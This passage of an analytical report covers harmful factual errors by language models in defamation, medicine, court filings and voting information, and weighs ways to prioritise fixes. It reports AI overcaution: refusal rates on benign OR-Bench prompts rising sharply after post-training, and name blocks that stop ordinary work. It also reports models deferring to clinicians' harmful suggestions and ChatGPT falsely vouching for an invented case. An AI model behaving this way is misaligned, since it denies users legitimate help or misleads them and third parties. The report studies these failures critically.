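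| German order to stop a statement | People and companies | An unlawful statement attributable to the company, but no fault |
| GDPR duty of accuracy | Living people | Inaccurate personal data that the company failed to take reasonable steps to correct |

The Georgia court rejected a zero-error standard most directly when it held that a company is not at fault for a particular error merely because it knows its system can err. American law therefore tolerates even a high error rate if the company takes reasonable care and does not know about the specific falsehood. PPC Land, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that no American court had awarded damages against a chatbot maker by October 2025.

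German law comes closer, because one false statement can be enough for an injunction, no matter how careful the company was. But the Munich judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. They did not need to, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February 2026.

After a court issues an injunction, the company effectively may not repeat the listed statements even once. Google told the Munich court that the disputed text had already disappeared after an update to its system, but the judges were not satisfied because nobody could reliably rule out that the algorithms would produce it again. A company can meet this standard for a few sentences about two publishers, if necessary by showing no overview when someone searches for their names. German courts also fine the company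 for a repetition only if it is to blame.

In all these systems, a complaint makes the victim's position much stronger. It gives an American public figure evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false, it removed the main open question in Munich, and under the GDPR it makes it hard to argue that no reasonable step was available. The doctor in Aachen got his order less than four weeks after his colleague warned him. Without that warning he would not have known to complain, and anyone searching for his name and that word could have kept reading about another man's conviction.

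## Errors in health, law and voting information

Bad medical advice, invented court cases and wrong voting deadlines are also candidates for fixing first, alongside false accusations, because they can do serious harm, often to someone who never used the model. These errors differ in how easily people notice them and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Medical advice, graded by doctors

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how much harm could follow if a doctor acted on a model's advice. They wrote 100 cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. For these cases they listed 4,249 steps a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or referring the patient. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each step on a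 nine-point scale, which runs from steps that could cause severe harm if taken to steps that could cause severe harm if left out. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. On clearly appropriate or inappropriate steps, their ratings fell within three adjacent points 95.5% of the time.

In mid-2026, researchers tested 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma whose last infusion of a cancer drug had caused a dangerous reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the dose more slowly, with other drugs to dampen the reaction.

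More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. An omission is not a hallucination, because the model states nothing false, and even a harmful recommendation may contain no false statement of fact. Eliminating hallucinations would probably not prevent most of these errors, although a false statement about the diagnosis can lead a model to omit the right test.

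A model does not become safe for patients simply by declining medical questions, because a refusal leaves out all the advice an answer could have given. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than for any model they evaluated. Refusing would usually do less harm than doing nothing, because a doctor who gets a refusal can still ask someone else.

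*IatroBench* (2026), another test of medical omissions, scores the harm from what an answer leaves out from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). On one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity such as drug use less dangerous), GPT-5.2 got a 4, while four of the other five models got a 1. GPT-5.2 got a 0 on several scenarios in another group. This pattern is consistent with a model being overcautious on particular topics, but a few scenarios are not enough to establish that.

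The reported share of omissions in the Stanford test is probably too high. A program graded the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But it often counted a step as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omitted steps were counselling or follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. The percentages also come from test cases, so they don't measure how often patients are injured.

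A doctor normally reviews a model's advice before it reaches the patient. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 American generalists each wrote treatment plans for six cases, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without any AI. Access to the model improved the plans, but the doctors often left out good advice it gave them, and their plans still scored lower than those of leading models working alone. The trial scored whole plans, so it does not show how often doctors catch a dangerous recommendation.

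### Repeating a doctor's mistake

A doctor is even less likely to catch an error that began as the doctor's own idea. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models repeat harmful suggestions from the people they are supposed to help. The researchers added notes from a fictional inexperienced clinician to 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The notes left out the correct diagnosis and proposed next steps that could delay the right treatment or injure the patient. The researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, running each case 20 times.

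Clinicians sorted the proposed steps into the World Health Organization's classes of harm. *Mild* harm needs little or no treatment. *Moderate* harm needs more treatment, lengthens a hospital stay or has lasting effects. *Severe* harm requires a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life or causes major long-term damage. The last class is *death*. A second clinician independently rated 114 of the 259 steps and chose the same class for 78.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.716. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the more serious class. They dropped 13 steps that would have caused no harm, leaving 246.

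The table gives averages across the 21 configurations. The number of steps in each class is calculated from the published percentages.

| Class of harm | Steps | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models were thus less likely to repeat the most dangerous suggestions, but they did not reliably reject them. GPT-4o, an old model, repeated 21 of the 27 potentially fatal ones at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning effort repeated three. The third column overstates the risk to a doctor who asks only once, and it includes steps that a model would sometimes have proposed on its own. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful suggestions rose by at most about half a percentage point after it received them.

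Lopez and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. One is to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs, which removes most of the harmful repetitions but also about a fifth of the helpful suggestions. The other, which takes less computing, is to tell the model that the clinician is inexperienced or unsure. Prompts of this kind clearly worked best on the least serious errors. Across three models, they cut the share of mild-harm steps repeated at least once from 53.1% to 20.7%, but the share of potentially fatal ones only from 29.6% to 23.5%. With one of the prompts, GPT-5 repeated 14 of the potentially fatal steps instead of 11, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

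The patient bears the harm but usually never sees the doctor's exchange with the model. The model's answer repeats an idea the doctor already had and looks like a second opinion, which makes the mistake harder to notice. An unnecessary blood test is soon over, but most harm in the two highest classes can't be undone.

### Invented court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The total had tripled since the end of December 2025, when it was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

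Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though it also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the hallucinated material consists of fake citations, but the database also covers other AI-generated arguments. It does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and its count cannot include fabrications that nobody discovered.

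The count is therefore not an error rate, which would also require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI and how many fabrications judges miss. The increase could come from wider use of AI, more alert judges or better reporting, since people submit cases to the database. Measuring an actual rate requires testing the tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are meant for lawyers, and many people use ordinary chatbots instead.

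The best-known sanctions case is *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline lawsuit that Rawte and colleagues mention. Roberto Mata sued Avianca in New York because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight in 2019. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers replied with a brief that relied on several decisions ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

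Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, went back to ChatGPT for the text, and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed the results with the court. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases.

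On 22 June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as the writer of an invented decision. He accepted in his opinion that lawyers may use reliable AI tools, but he counted it heavily against these two that they stood by the cases after Avianca and the court had questioned them. On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late, so the invented cases delayed the outcome but probably did not change it.

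A case citation is one of the easiest statements to check, because it gives the volume and page where the decision should be. Avianca's lawyers found the problem as soon as they looked, but Schwartz had not checked because he thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine that could not make up a case. Before chatbots, that would have been a reasonable assumption about a research tool, since a lawyer who found a citation in a legal database had normally found the decision too. A citation in the same precise format still looks as if somebody has checked it.

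Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented cases still appear in court filings despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Judges who reprimand lawyers often name the invented cases in their decisions, so legal databases have had to choose how to represent authorities that don't exist. A hurried lawyer who searches for one of these names may now get a result.

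Lawyers who file invented cases risk fines and their reputations, but they also harm other people. The opposing side spends money looking for decisions that do not exist, and the court spends time on them. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a January ruling in which Judge Linda Kevins of New York also counted as victims the judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. It adds that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

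Most of this damage can be repaired while the case is still open, since the judge can ignore the citation and order the lawyer to pay the other side's costs. Repair is much harder if the judge relies on an invented case and nobody appeals. An opponent's lawyer has good reason to check the citation, but an opponent without a lawyer may not know how. A judge is more likely to rely on a real case cited for something it doesn't say, because it would turn up in the kind of search that exposed *Varghese* as fake.

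### Voting rules

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), which reports a test of seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The company Dewey Digital ran the test, using popular questions from Google's autocomplete about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

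Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. The risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer therefore depended heavily on the chatbot, and voters have no obvious way of knowing which one to choose.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported much more favourable results. Researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voting questions in late 2025 and found factual errors in 8.2% and 6.9% of responses, respectively. In January and February 2026, they found no errors in 402 more responses. But Google had begun to replace its written answers with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong, and at least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. The second round also covered only three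 states, compared with six in the first. The two organisations used different questions, places and dates, so their results do not show that ChatGPT got worse between February and October.

An answer with no false statements can still leave out information voters need. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers, mostly because the field in Arizona was large and still changing. A test's reported error rate depends on whether it counts such omissions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which the rate of wrong basic information reached 48%.

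Many of these errors are outdated facts rather than inventions. Deadlines and procedures vary by state, sometimes by county, and change between elections, so a model's training data often contains rules from an earlier election. The remedy is to use current information from the office that sets the rules.

ChatGPT already does something like this for one question, the location of the nearest polling place. It mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its responses to that question, compared with 33.6% for the other questions. States United explains that a chatbot can't identify a voter's precinct without an address, so it has to send the voter elsewhere. This is better than a bare refusal because the voter still learns where to find the answer. Bare refusals also affect some voters more than others. Innovating for the Public Good found that the same voting questions ended in a refusal,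 an error message or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% in English.

A voter can check a date on an official website in a minute, but someone who trusts the chatbot has no reason to. They may discover the mistake only at a closed polling station, when it is too late to vote. A model may also give the same wrong date to everyone who asks in a state, and a few hundred missing votes could change the result of a close race. None of these tests measured how many people failed to vote because of an AI's answer.

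### Comparing the three classes

The frequencies in the table below are not comparable, so they cannot be used to rank the classes of error. The medical figure is a share of difficult test cases, the voting figure is a share of answers to common questions, and the legal figure is a total with no denominator. Severity is always partly a matter of judgment. Physicians graded the medical errors systematically, but the severity entries for law and voting rest on much less evidence, as do all the entries on detection and repair.

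| | Health | Law | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | *Measured:* potentially severe errors in 2.9–24.6% of test cases, mostly omissions | *Measured:* 2,184 listed cases. The rate per filing is unknown | *Measured:* 13.9% of answers about voting wrong or outdated |
| Severity | *Judged by physicians:* from mild harm to death | *Judged:* usually wasted time and money, occasionally a lost case | *Judged by the testers:* 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, at worst costing a vote |
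| Detectability | *Judged:* low, especially when the model repeats the doctor's own idea | *Judged:* high for invented cases if anyone looks, low for real cases misdescribed | *Judged:* high for a voter who checks the official site, but few have a reason to |
| Reversibility | *Judged:* good for mild harm, poor or none for the worst | *Judged:* good until the case is over | *Judged:* good before the deadline, none afterwards |
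| Who bears the harm | *Judged:* patients | *Judged:* opponents, courts and clients, as well as the lawyer | *Judged:* voters, and candidates in close races |

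## Should the most harmful errors be fixed first?

False accusations, dangerous medical advice and wrong voting deadlines have no common unit of harm, but developers still have to decide which to work on. The argument for starting with the most harmful errors has five premises:

1. Language models will keep making factual errors for now.
2. Some of these errors do far more harm than others.
3. Developers can estimate how much harm each class of error does.
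4. Developers can reduce the errors in one class by working on it directly.
5. Work on one class does not make the others worse.

If all five are true, developers who fix the worst classes of error first will prevent more harm than developers who treat every error alike, provided that the repairs take about the same effort, which they often don't.

Errors will persist for a while, but they are becoming rarer, so a fix for one class of error may be out of date by the time it is ready. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the model that became ChatGPT's default in May made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in ChatGPT in August, cut the error rate on such prompts by roughly another 60%. If the two tests are comparable, about a fifth of the original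 errors remained (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19).

The prospect of better models is a good reason to prefer quick repairs to slow ones, but not a reason to wait. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT's default model, so even if a new version made 80% fewer errors, many would remain. A better model next year also does not help someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer today. And if every class of error shrank by the same 80%, each would still cause the same share of the harm, so their ranking would not change.

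### Frequency, severity and the cost of repair

Minor errors are much more common than grave ones, so severity alone does not determine which class does the most harm. A class's total harm is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm of each. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a million wrong birthdays a day, each doing 1 unit of harm, and makes 2,000 false criminal accusations a day, each doing 999 units. The accusations do about twice as much harm in total. If there were only 500 accusations a day, the wrong birthdays would do more harm.

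The work needed to fix an error can reverse the order again. Suppose connecting a database of birthdays would take a month and remove most of the wrong dates, while a system for checking accusations would take ten months and catch half of the false ones.

| Invented figures | Wrong birthdays | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm per error | 1 | 999 |
| Harm per day | 1,000,000 | 1,998,000 |
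| Share of errors the repair removes | 90% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per day | 900,000 | 999,000 |
| Time to build the repair | 1 month | 10 months |

One team has to build both repairs. If it starts with the accusations, the birthday repair arrives ten months late, which allows about 270 million units of avoidable harm (900,000 a day for 300 days). If it starts with the birthdays, the accusation repair arrives one month late, which allows about 30 million. The team should fix the birthdays first, even though the accusations do more harm. Errors should therefore be ranked by how much harm fixing them prevents per month of work.

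This calculation assumes that enough trivial harms can outweigh a grave one. Someone who thinks that no number of wrong birthdays is as bad as one false accusation of murder will reject the calculation and fix the accusations first, whatever the cost. That view is hard to hold without limit, because it would justify spending the whole budget on eliminating the last false accusation while every other kind of error multiplied.

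Serious errors are not always hard to fix, though. Searching the linked articles for the German doctor's name would have exposed that mistake, and such a check is much simpler than retraining a model.

### Estimating the harm of a class

Kalai and colleagues consider harm-based penalties impractical because the harm an error causes varies with the situation. Müller and colleagues point out that the harm also depends on how the reader interprets the answer.

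Deciding which errors to fix first requires only estimates of the average harm from each kind of error. Both objections are right about single answers, since nobody can tell from a sentence whether its reader will act on it. But averages can be known without predicting single cases, as when an insurer knows that motorcycles are riskier than buses without knowing who will crash.

Averages still require someone to judge severity, and experts can disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about mental health. All three used the same instructions and scored eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually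 want at least 0.40.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. On one of the eight aspects, they agreed less than chance would predict. Adding more raters would not solve the problem, because the differences were systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches to their work, which emphasized safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. An average of such ratings may describe an approach that none of the raters would defend.

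The psychiatrists' disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a model on one "correct" response to a suicidal user, but it is less serious for ranking factual errors. The psychiatrists judged how well a model had responded to a person in distress, which is partly a question of clinical philosophy. The physicians who graded individual medical steps in the Stanford and *New England Journal of Medicine* cases agreed much more closely, and they mostly judged what injury a step could cause.

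A ranking can also stay the same when experts disagree considerably. If one class of error does a hundred times as much harm as another, the order won't change because two experts' estimates differ by a factor of three. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement instead of averaging it away, and developers could do this by calculating a separate ranking from each expert's ratings. A class that comes first in every ranking is a safe choice to fix first. Where the order changes, the choice depends on values, and developers should say whose values they used.

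*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looks for language in medical advice that could lead to harm if a patient acted on it, such as treatment instructions, warnings that a drug is unsuitable, and statements about urgency. It doesn't judge whether the advice is correct, partly because experts disagree about that too. This is a sensible way to choose which answers to check, but a poor measure of error, because a correct instruction to go to hospital immediately also contains such language. A developer who tried only to lower the score could produce a model that leaves out the advice patients most need.

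### A confidence threshold based on harm

Estimates of harm can also determine when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining costs *A* points. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, and abstaining earns −*A*. Answering is better when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*A*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L* − *A*, so the model should answer when

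*p* > (*L* − *A*) / (1 + *L*)

With *A* = 0, this is the same rule as the penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*. The new element is *A*, the penalty for not answering. A wrong answer is worse than no answer by *L* − *A*, and a right answer is better than no answer by 1 + *A*. The threshold is the first amount divided by the sum of the two.

The values in the following table are invented to show how the formula works.

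| Question | Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Cost of abstaining (*A*) | Calculation | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | 1 | 0 | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| Whether a named person committed a crime | 999 | 0 | 999 / 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Urgent health advice | 9 | 3 | 6 / 10 | 60% |

A model that is 95% confident in all three cases should give the birthday and the health advice but not make the accusation. The threshold for the health advice is only 60% because someone with chest pain may lose time if a chatbot declines to answer. If declining did no harm, the threshold would be 90%.

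Declining more helpfully raises the threshold again. If the model withholds its diagnosis but tells the user to call an ambulance, the harm from abstaining might fall from 3 to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 85%. ChatGPT similarly reduces the harm from abstaining when it sends people who ask for their polling place to the state's election site.

The formula also needs a separate penalty *L* for each possible answer, because different wrong answers to the same question can do different harm. If someone asks whether a childminder has a conviction for violence, a false "yes" can ruin the childminder, while a false "no" can endanger a child.

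The larger difficulty is that the threshold works only if the confidence estimate is accurate. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so there is little reason to trust them when the penalty is 999. To show with 95% confidence that a 99.9% threshold keeps false accusations below one in a thousand, a tester would have to examine about 3,000 accusations and find no errors (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For accusations, requiring a source that names the person and supports the claim makes more sense than relying on the model's confidence.

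### Separate tests for high-stakes questions

OpenAI has reported results on high-stakes questions for several ChatGPT models in 2026. VentureBeat reported that, on questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less than its predecessor with web access and 19.7% less without it.

| Reduction in factual errors | High-stakes prompts | Conversations users had flagged | Fact-heavy everyday prompts |
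|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, compared with GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% | 37.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | Over 60% | About 30% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% | About 60% |

In the August test, a language model with web access checked the answers for false claims. Luna, the smaller of the two new models, improved about twice as much on high-stakes prompts as on the others. A focus on medicine, law and finance could explain this difference, but OpenAI does not attribute it to targeted work, and Sol, the larger model, improved equally on all three sets of prompts. Accuracy on medical and legal facts may also be easier to improve because good public sources exist for them.

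The figures are better evidence that progress on high-stakes questions need not come at the expense of others, since errors fell on every set. They do not show how much harm remains, because a 60% reduction could take an error rate from 10% to 4% or from 40% to 16%, and OpenAI chose difficult prompts that do not represent ordinary use.

The high-stakes set also contains only medical, legal and financial prompts. It leaves out false accusations and voting rules, so a company's models could improve greatly on it and still defame people as often as before. OpenAI also may not keep reporting a separate high-stakes score. In the contents list of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, the only item under hallucinations is about cases flagged by users.

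### Testing for defamation before release

The Swiss developers of Apertus, a family of language models that anyone can download, tested for false statements about private people before releasing version 1.5 in October 2026. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. In one, testers used a two-stage prompt to try to make the model confirm a lawsuit that did not exist. In the other, they looked for biographies that contained enough correct detail to identify a private person but were otherwise wrong. The tests closely resemble the cases of Wolf River Electric, which complained about reports of a nonexistent lawsuit, and Holmen, whose real home town and children appeared alongside invented murders.

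The testers used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. Results varied widely between languages and names. The model refused to produce a biography in the vast majority of cases, and those it did produce came with disclaimers or could not reasonably be connected with a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the team had included because it has relatively little training data. A test of harmful health advice showed the same weakness.

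The team decided that these results did not justify blocking the release, because the model did better than other commonly used open models. That is a low standard. Meeting it shows that releasing Apertus probably did not make matters worse, but it does not help someone whom the model defames in Serbian. The team also does not report how many prompts it tested or how many failures it found, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate.

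The good results on defamation may owe as much to a general readiness to refuse as to any ability to recognise risky claims about people. The developers also measured how often the models refused questions from the hard part of OR-Bench, a test of prompts that tend to look more dangerous than they are. During post-training, refusals rose from 3.6% to 81.5% for the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the larger one. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful.

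Still, the test is worth copying. It takes a few people with a list of names, and it covers a class of error that OpenAI's high-stakes set leaves out. It matters most for downloadable models, because a developer who learns of a false accusation after release cannot correct every copy. The Apertus team can send out updates, but each person who downloaded the model has to install them. The team did not specifically test legal, financial or electoral advice, so its tests, like OpenAI's set, covered only some of the harmful classes of error.

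### Blocked names

One blunt way to prevent false accusations is to stop a chatbot from writing certain names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". It did the same with several other names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted for his part in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and let ChatGPT write it again.

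A name filter is quick to install and works however the model phrases the accusation. It needs no estimate of confidence, so it protects someone in Hood's position even when the model is completely certain of its error.

But the filter affects everyone with the same name. David Mayer is a common name, and nobody called that could get ChatGPT to write them a CV or summarise a letter addressed to them. A blocked name can also interrupt work on unrelated documents that mention it, and someone could deliberately put the name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising the page.

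Even when a blocked name refers to the intended person, the filter removes true statements along with false ones. Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from calling him a criminal, but also from explaining that he was the whistleblower. And if anyone can have their name blocked on request, people who have committed fraud or abuse will ask too.

Under the same formula, the decision to answer depends heavily on the value of true warnings. Suppose a chatbot is about to link 10,000 people to crimes, correctly in 9,900 cases and falsely in 100. With the invented values for accusations, answering earns 9,900 points and loses 99,900, for a total of −90,000, so it is better to block all the statements. Now suppose that staying silent loses 99 points each time, because an employer or a parent may need the warning. Silence then loses 990,000 points, so answering is much better. The chatbot is 99% accurate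 in both cases, but the change in *A* lowers the threshold for answering from 99.9% to 90%.

Few accusations are worth that much to the reader, because most people who type a name into a search engine are not about to leave a child with that person. But a developer who sets *A* to zero for every accusation, as in the simple version of the example, assumes that no true accusation ever protects anyone.

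### Correction on notice

In a 2023 article on AI and libel, the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a narrower remedy. Once someone tells a company that its model is producing a particular false and damaging statement about them, the company should take reasonable steps to stop it. A company that does nothing can no longer claim it didn't know about the statement, which is the issue in the suits by Starbuck and Keene.

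Fixing errors in response to complaints avoids much of the difficulty of estimating harm. The company does not have to predict which of millions of names will appear in a false story, or how much the story will hurt, because people are more likely to complain about an invented crime than about a wrong middle name. The work also grows with the number of complaints rather than the number of people the model might mention.

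Instead of blocking a name entirely, a checking program could block only statements that link the person to the accusation, in any wording. ChatGPT could then discuss Hood's role as a whistleblower but not describe him as a convict. The program would make some mistakes in recognising paraphrases, and a narrow block may miss a new variation, as when an overview called Keene a "kingpin". It seems reasonable to cover restatements of the same accusation automatically and to require a new complaint for a different one.

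The company must also decide whether the complaint is true. A person with a real conviction can claim to be innocent, and the easiest response for the company is to block whatever anyone complains about. Asking for evidence helps. In the Aachen case, the doctor swore that the accusations were false, and he could have been punished for a false oath. The company can also check whether its own sources support the statement. If they don't, the company loses little by removing the statement, even if it is true.

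Correction on notice cannot be the only protection, because it begins after the damage, and the doctor learned of the accusations only by luck. Correction on notice also works much better for some errors than for others. A defamed person has a strong motive to complain, and the correction stops the same falsehood from being repeated. A patient who was given the wrong dose cannot undo it by writing to the company, and the next patient's question will be different. Errors about voting rules fall in between, because an election office could report a wrong deadline and one correction would help everyone who asked afterwards, but only if it came before the deadline.

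### The case for improving everything at once

The open-rubric tests that Kalai and colleagues propose are an alternative that doesn't require developers to rank harms. The stated thresholds can be arbitrary or even random, because the aim is for the model to follow any threshold it is given. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration* and suggest checking it by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds. The same model could then be used by a hospital that sets a high threshold and a quiz app that sets a low one.

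This division of labour has one clear advantage over working on each class of error separately. Better calibration would reduce confident errors about medicines, court cases and people at the same time, including in classes nobody has thought to list. Lists of harmful classes reflect past scandals. For example, work on false accusations began after people had suffered from them.

Recent results support general improvement too. If high-stakes prompts accounted for 80% of the harm (an invented figure), Luna's reductions of about 60% on those prompts and 30% on the rest would remove 54% of the total, while Sol's 60% reduction on all prompts would remove 60%. A general improvement is always at least as good as a targeted one of the same size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes those models' factuality to training methods similar to those used for the larger GPT-6 Astra, so a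 general advance can also spread to cheaper models.

However, general improvements do not always fix the worst errors. For example, warning models that a clinician was inexperienced prevented a much larger share of the mildly harmful repetitions than of the potentially fatal ones. An average over all errors would have made the warning look better than it was. Developers can find such gaps only by measuring the harmful classes of error separately, even if they then decide to work on all errors at once.

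Under behavioral calibration, whoever sets the confidence threshold still has to compare harms. A hospital may be able to do this, but an ordinary user who asks a chatbot about a neighbour does not state a threshold and has no reason to choose one that protects the neighbour. The developer of a general chatbot therefore sets the threshold by default. If the developer uses the same threshold for every question, they are treating a wrong birthday and a false accusation of murder as equally serious, which is a much worse judgment about harm than a rough estimate of how serious each error is.

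Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes, but it is, as they argue, a practical improvement on tests that give no credit for abstaining. The harm-based threshold builds on their framework, since its formula needs a reliable *p*. The two approaches compete mainly for staff and computing power. The case for working on particular classes of error is therefore strongest for checks of the output that need little of either, and weakest for slow retraining that the next general model may make unnecessary.

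### Harm to people who never used the system

In the birthday example, the same person gains from a right answer and loses from a wrong one. With an accusation, the user benefits if it is right, but someone else is harmed if it is wrong. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it adds up points without regard to who gains or loses them.

There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. People generally accept that someone may take a risk for their own benefit but may not impose the same risk on a stranger. Users choose to consult a chatbot, see its warnings and can check what it tells them. Turley did none of these things, and learned of the invented accusation from a fellow law professor who had queried ChatGPT. Mata's opponents and the patients whose doctors asked a model for advice also had no say in whether a model was used.

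The difference between users and third parties is less clear than it sounds. Many users never chose to get an AI's answer, since AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results. A warning is also little use to a frightened person who cannot judge medical advice. Extra weight for third parties should not make one reader's brief false belief about a stranger count for more than the death of a user who followed wrong instructions.

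A moderate weight would have a limited effect on the threshold. Doubling the harm of a false accusation raises *L* from 999 to 1,998 and the threshold from 99.9% to 99.95%. That halves the allowed risk of error, but a model that cannot reliably meet the lower threshold will not reliably meet the higher one either.

The more practical reason to give third parties special attention is that companies have weaker incentives to protect them. Users who keep getting wrong answers can complain or switch to a competitor, but someone who has never used ChatGPT has no subscription to cancel and often doesn't know about the error. OpenAI's test set of conversations that users flagged as false will tend to miss these cases, because a reader who believes an accusation has no reason to flag it. Developers therefore have to look for such errors themselves, as the Apertus team did, and give people who don't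 use the service a way to report them.
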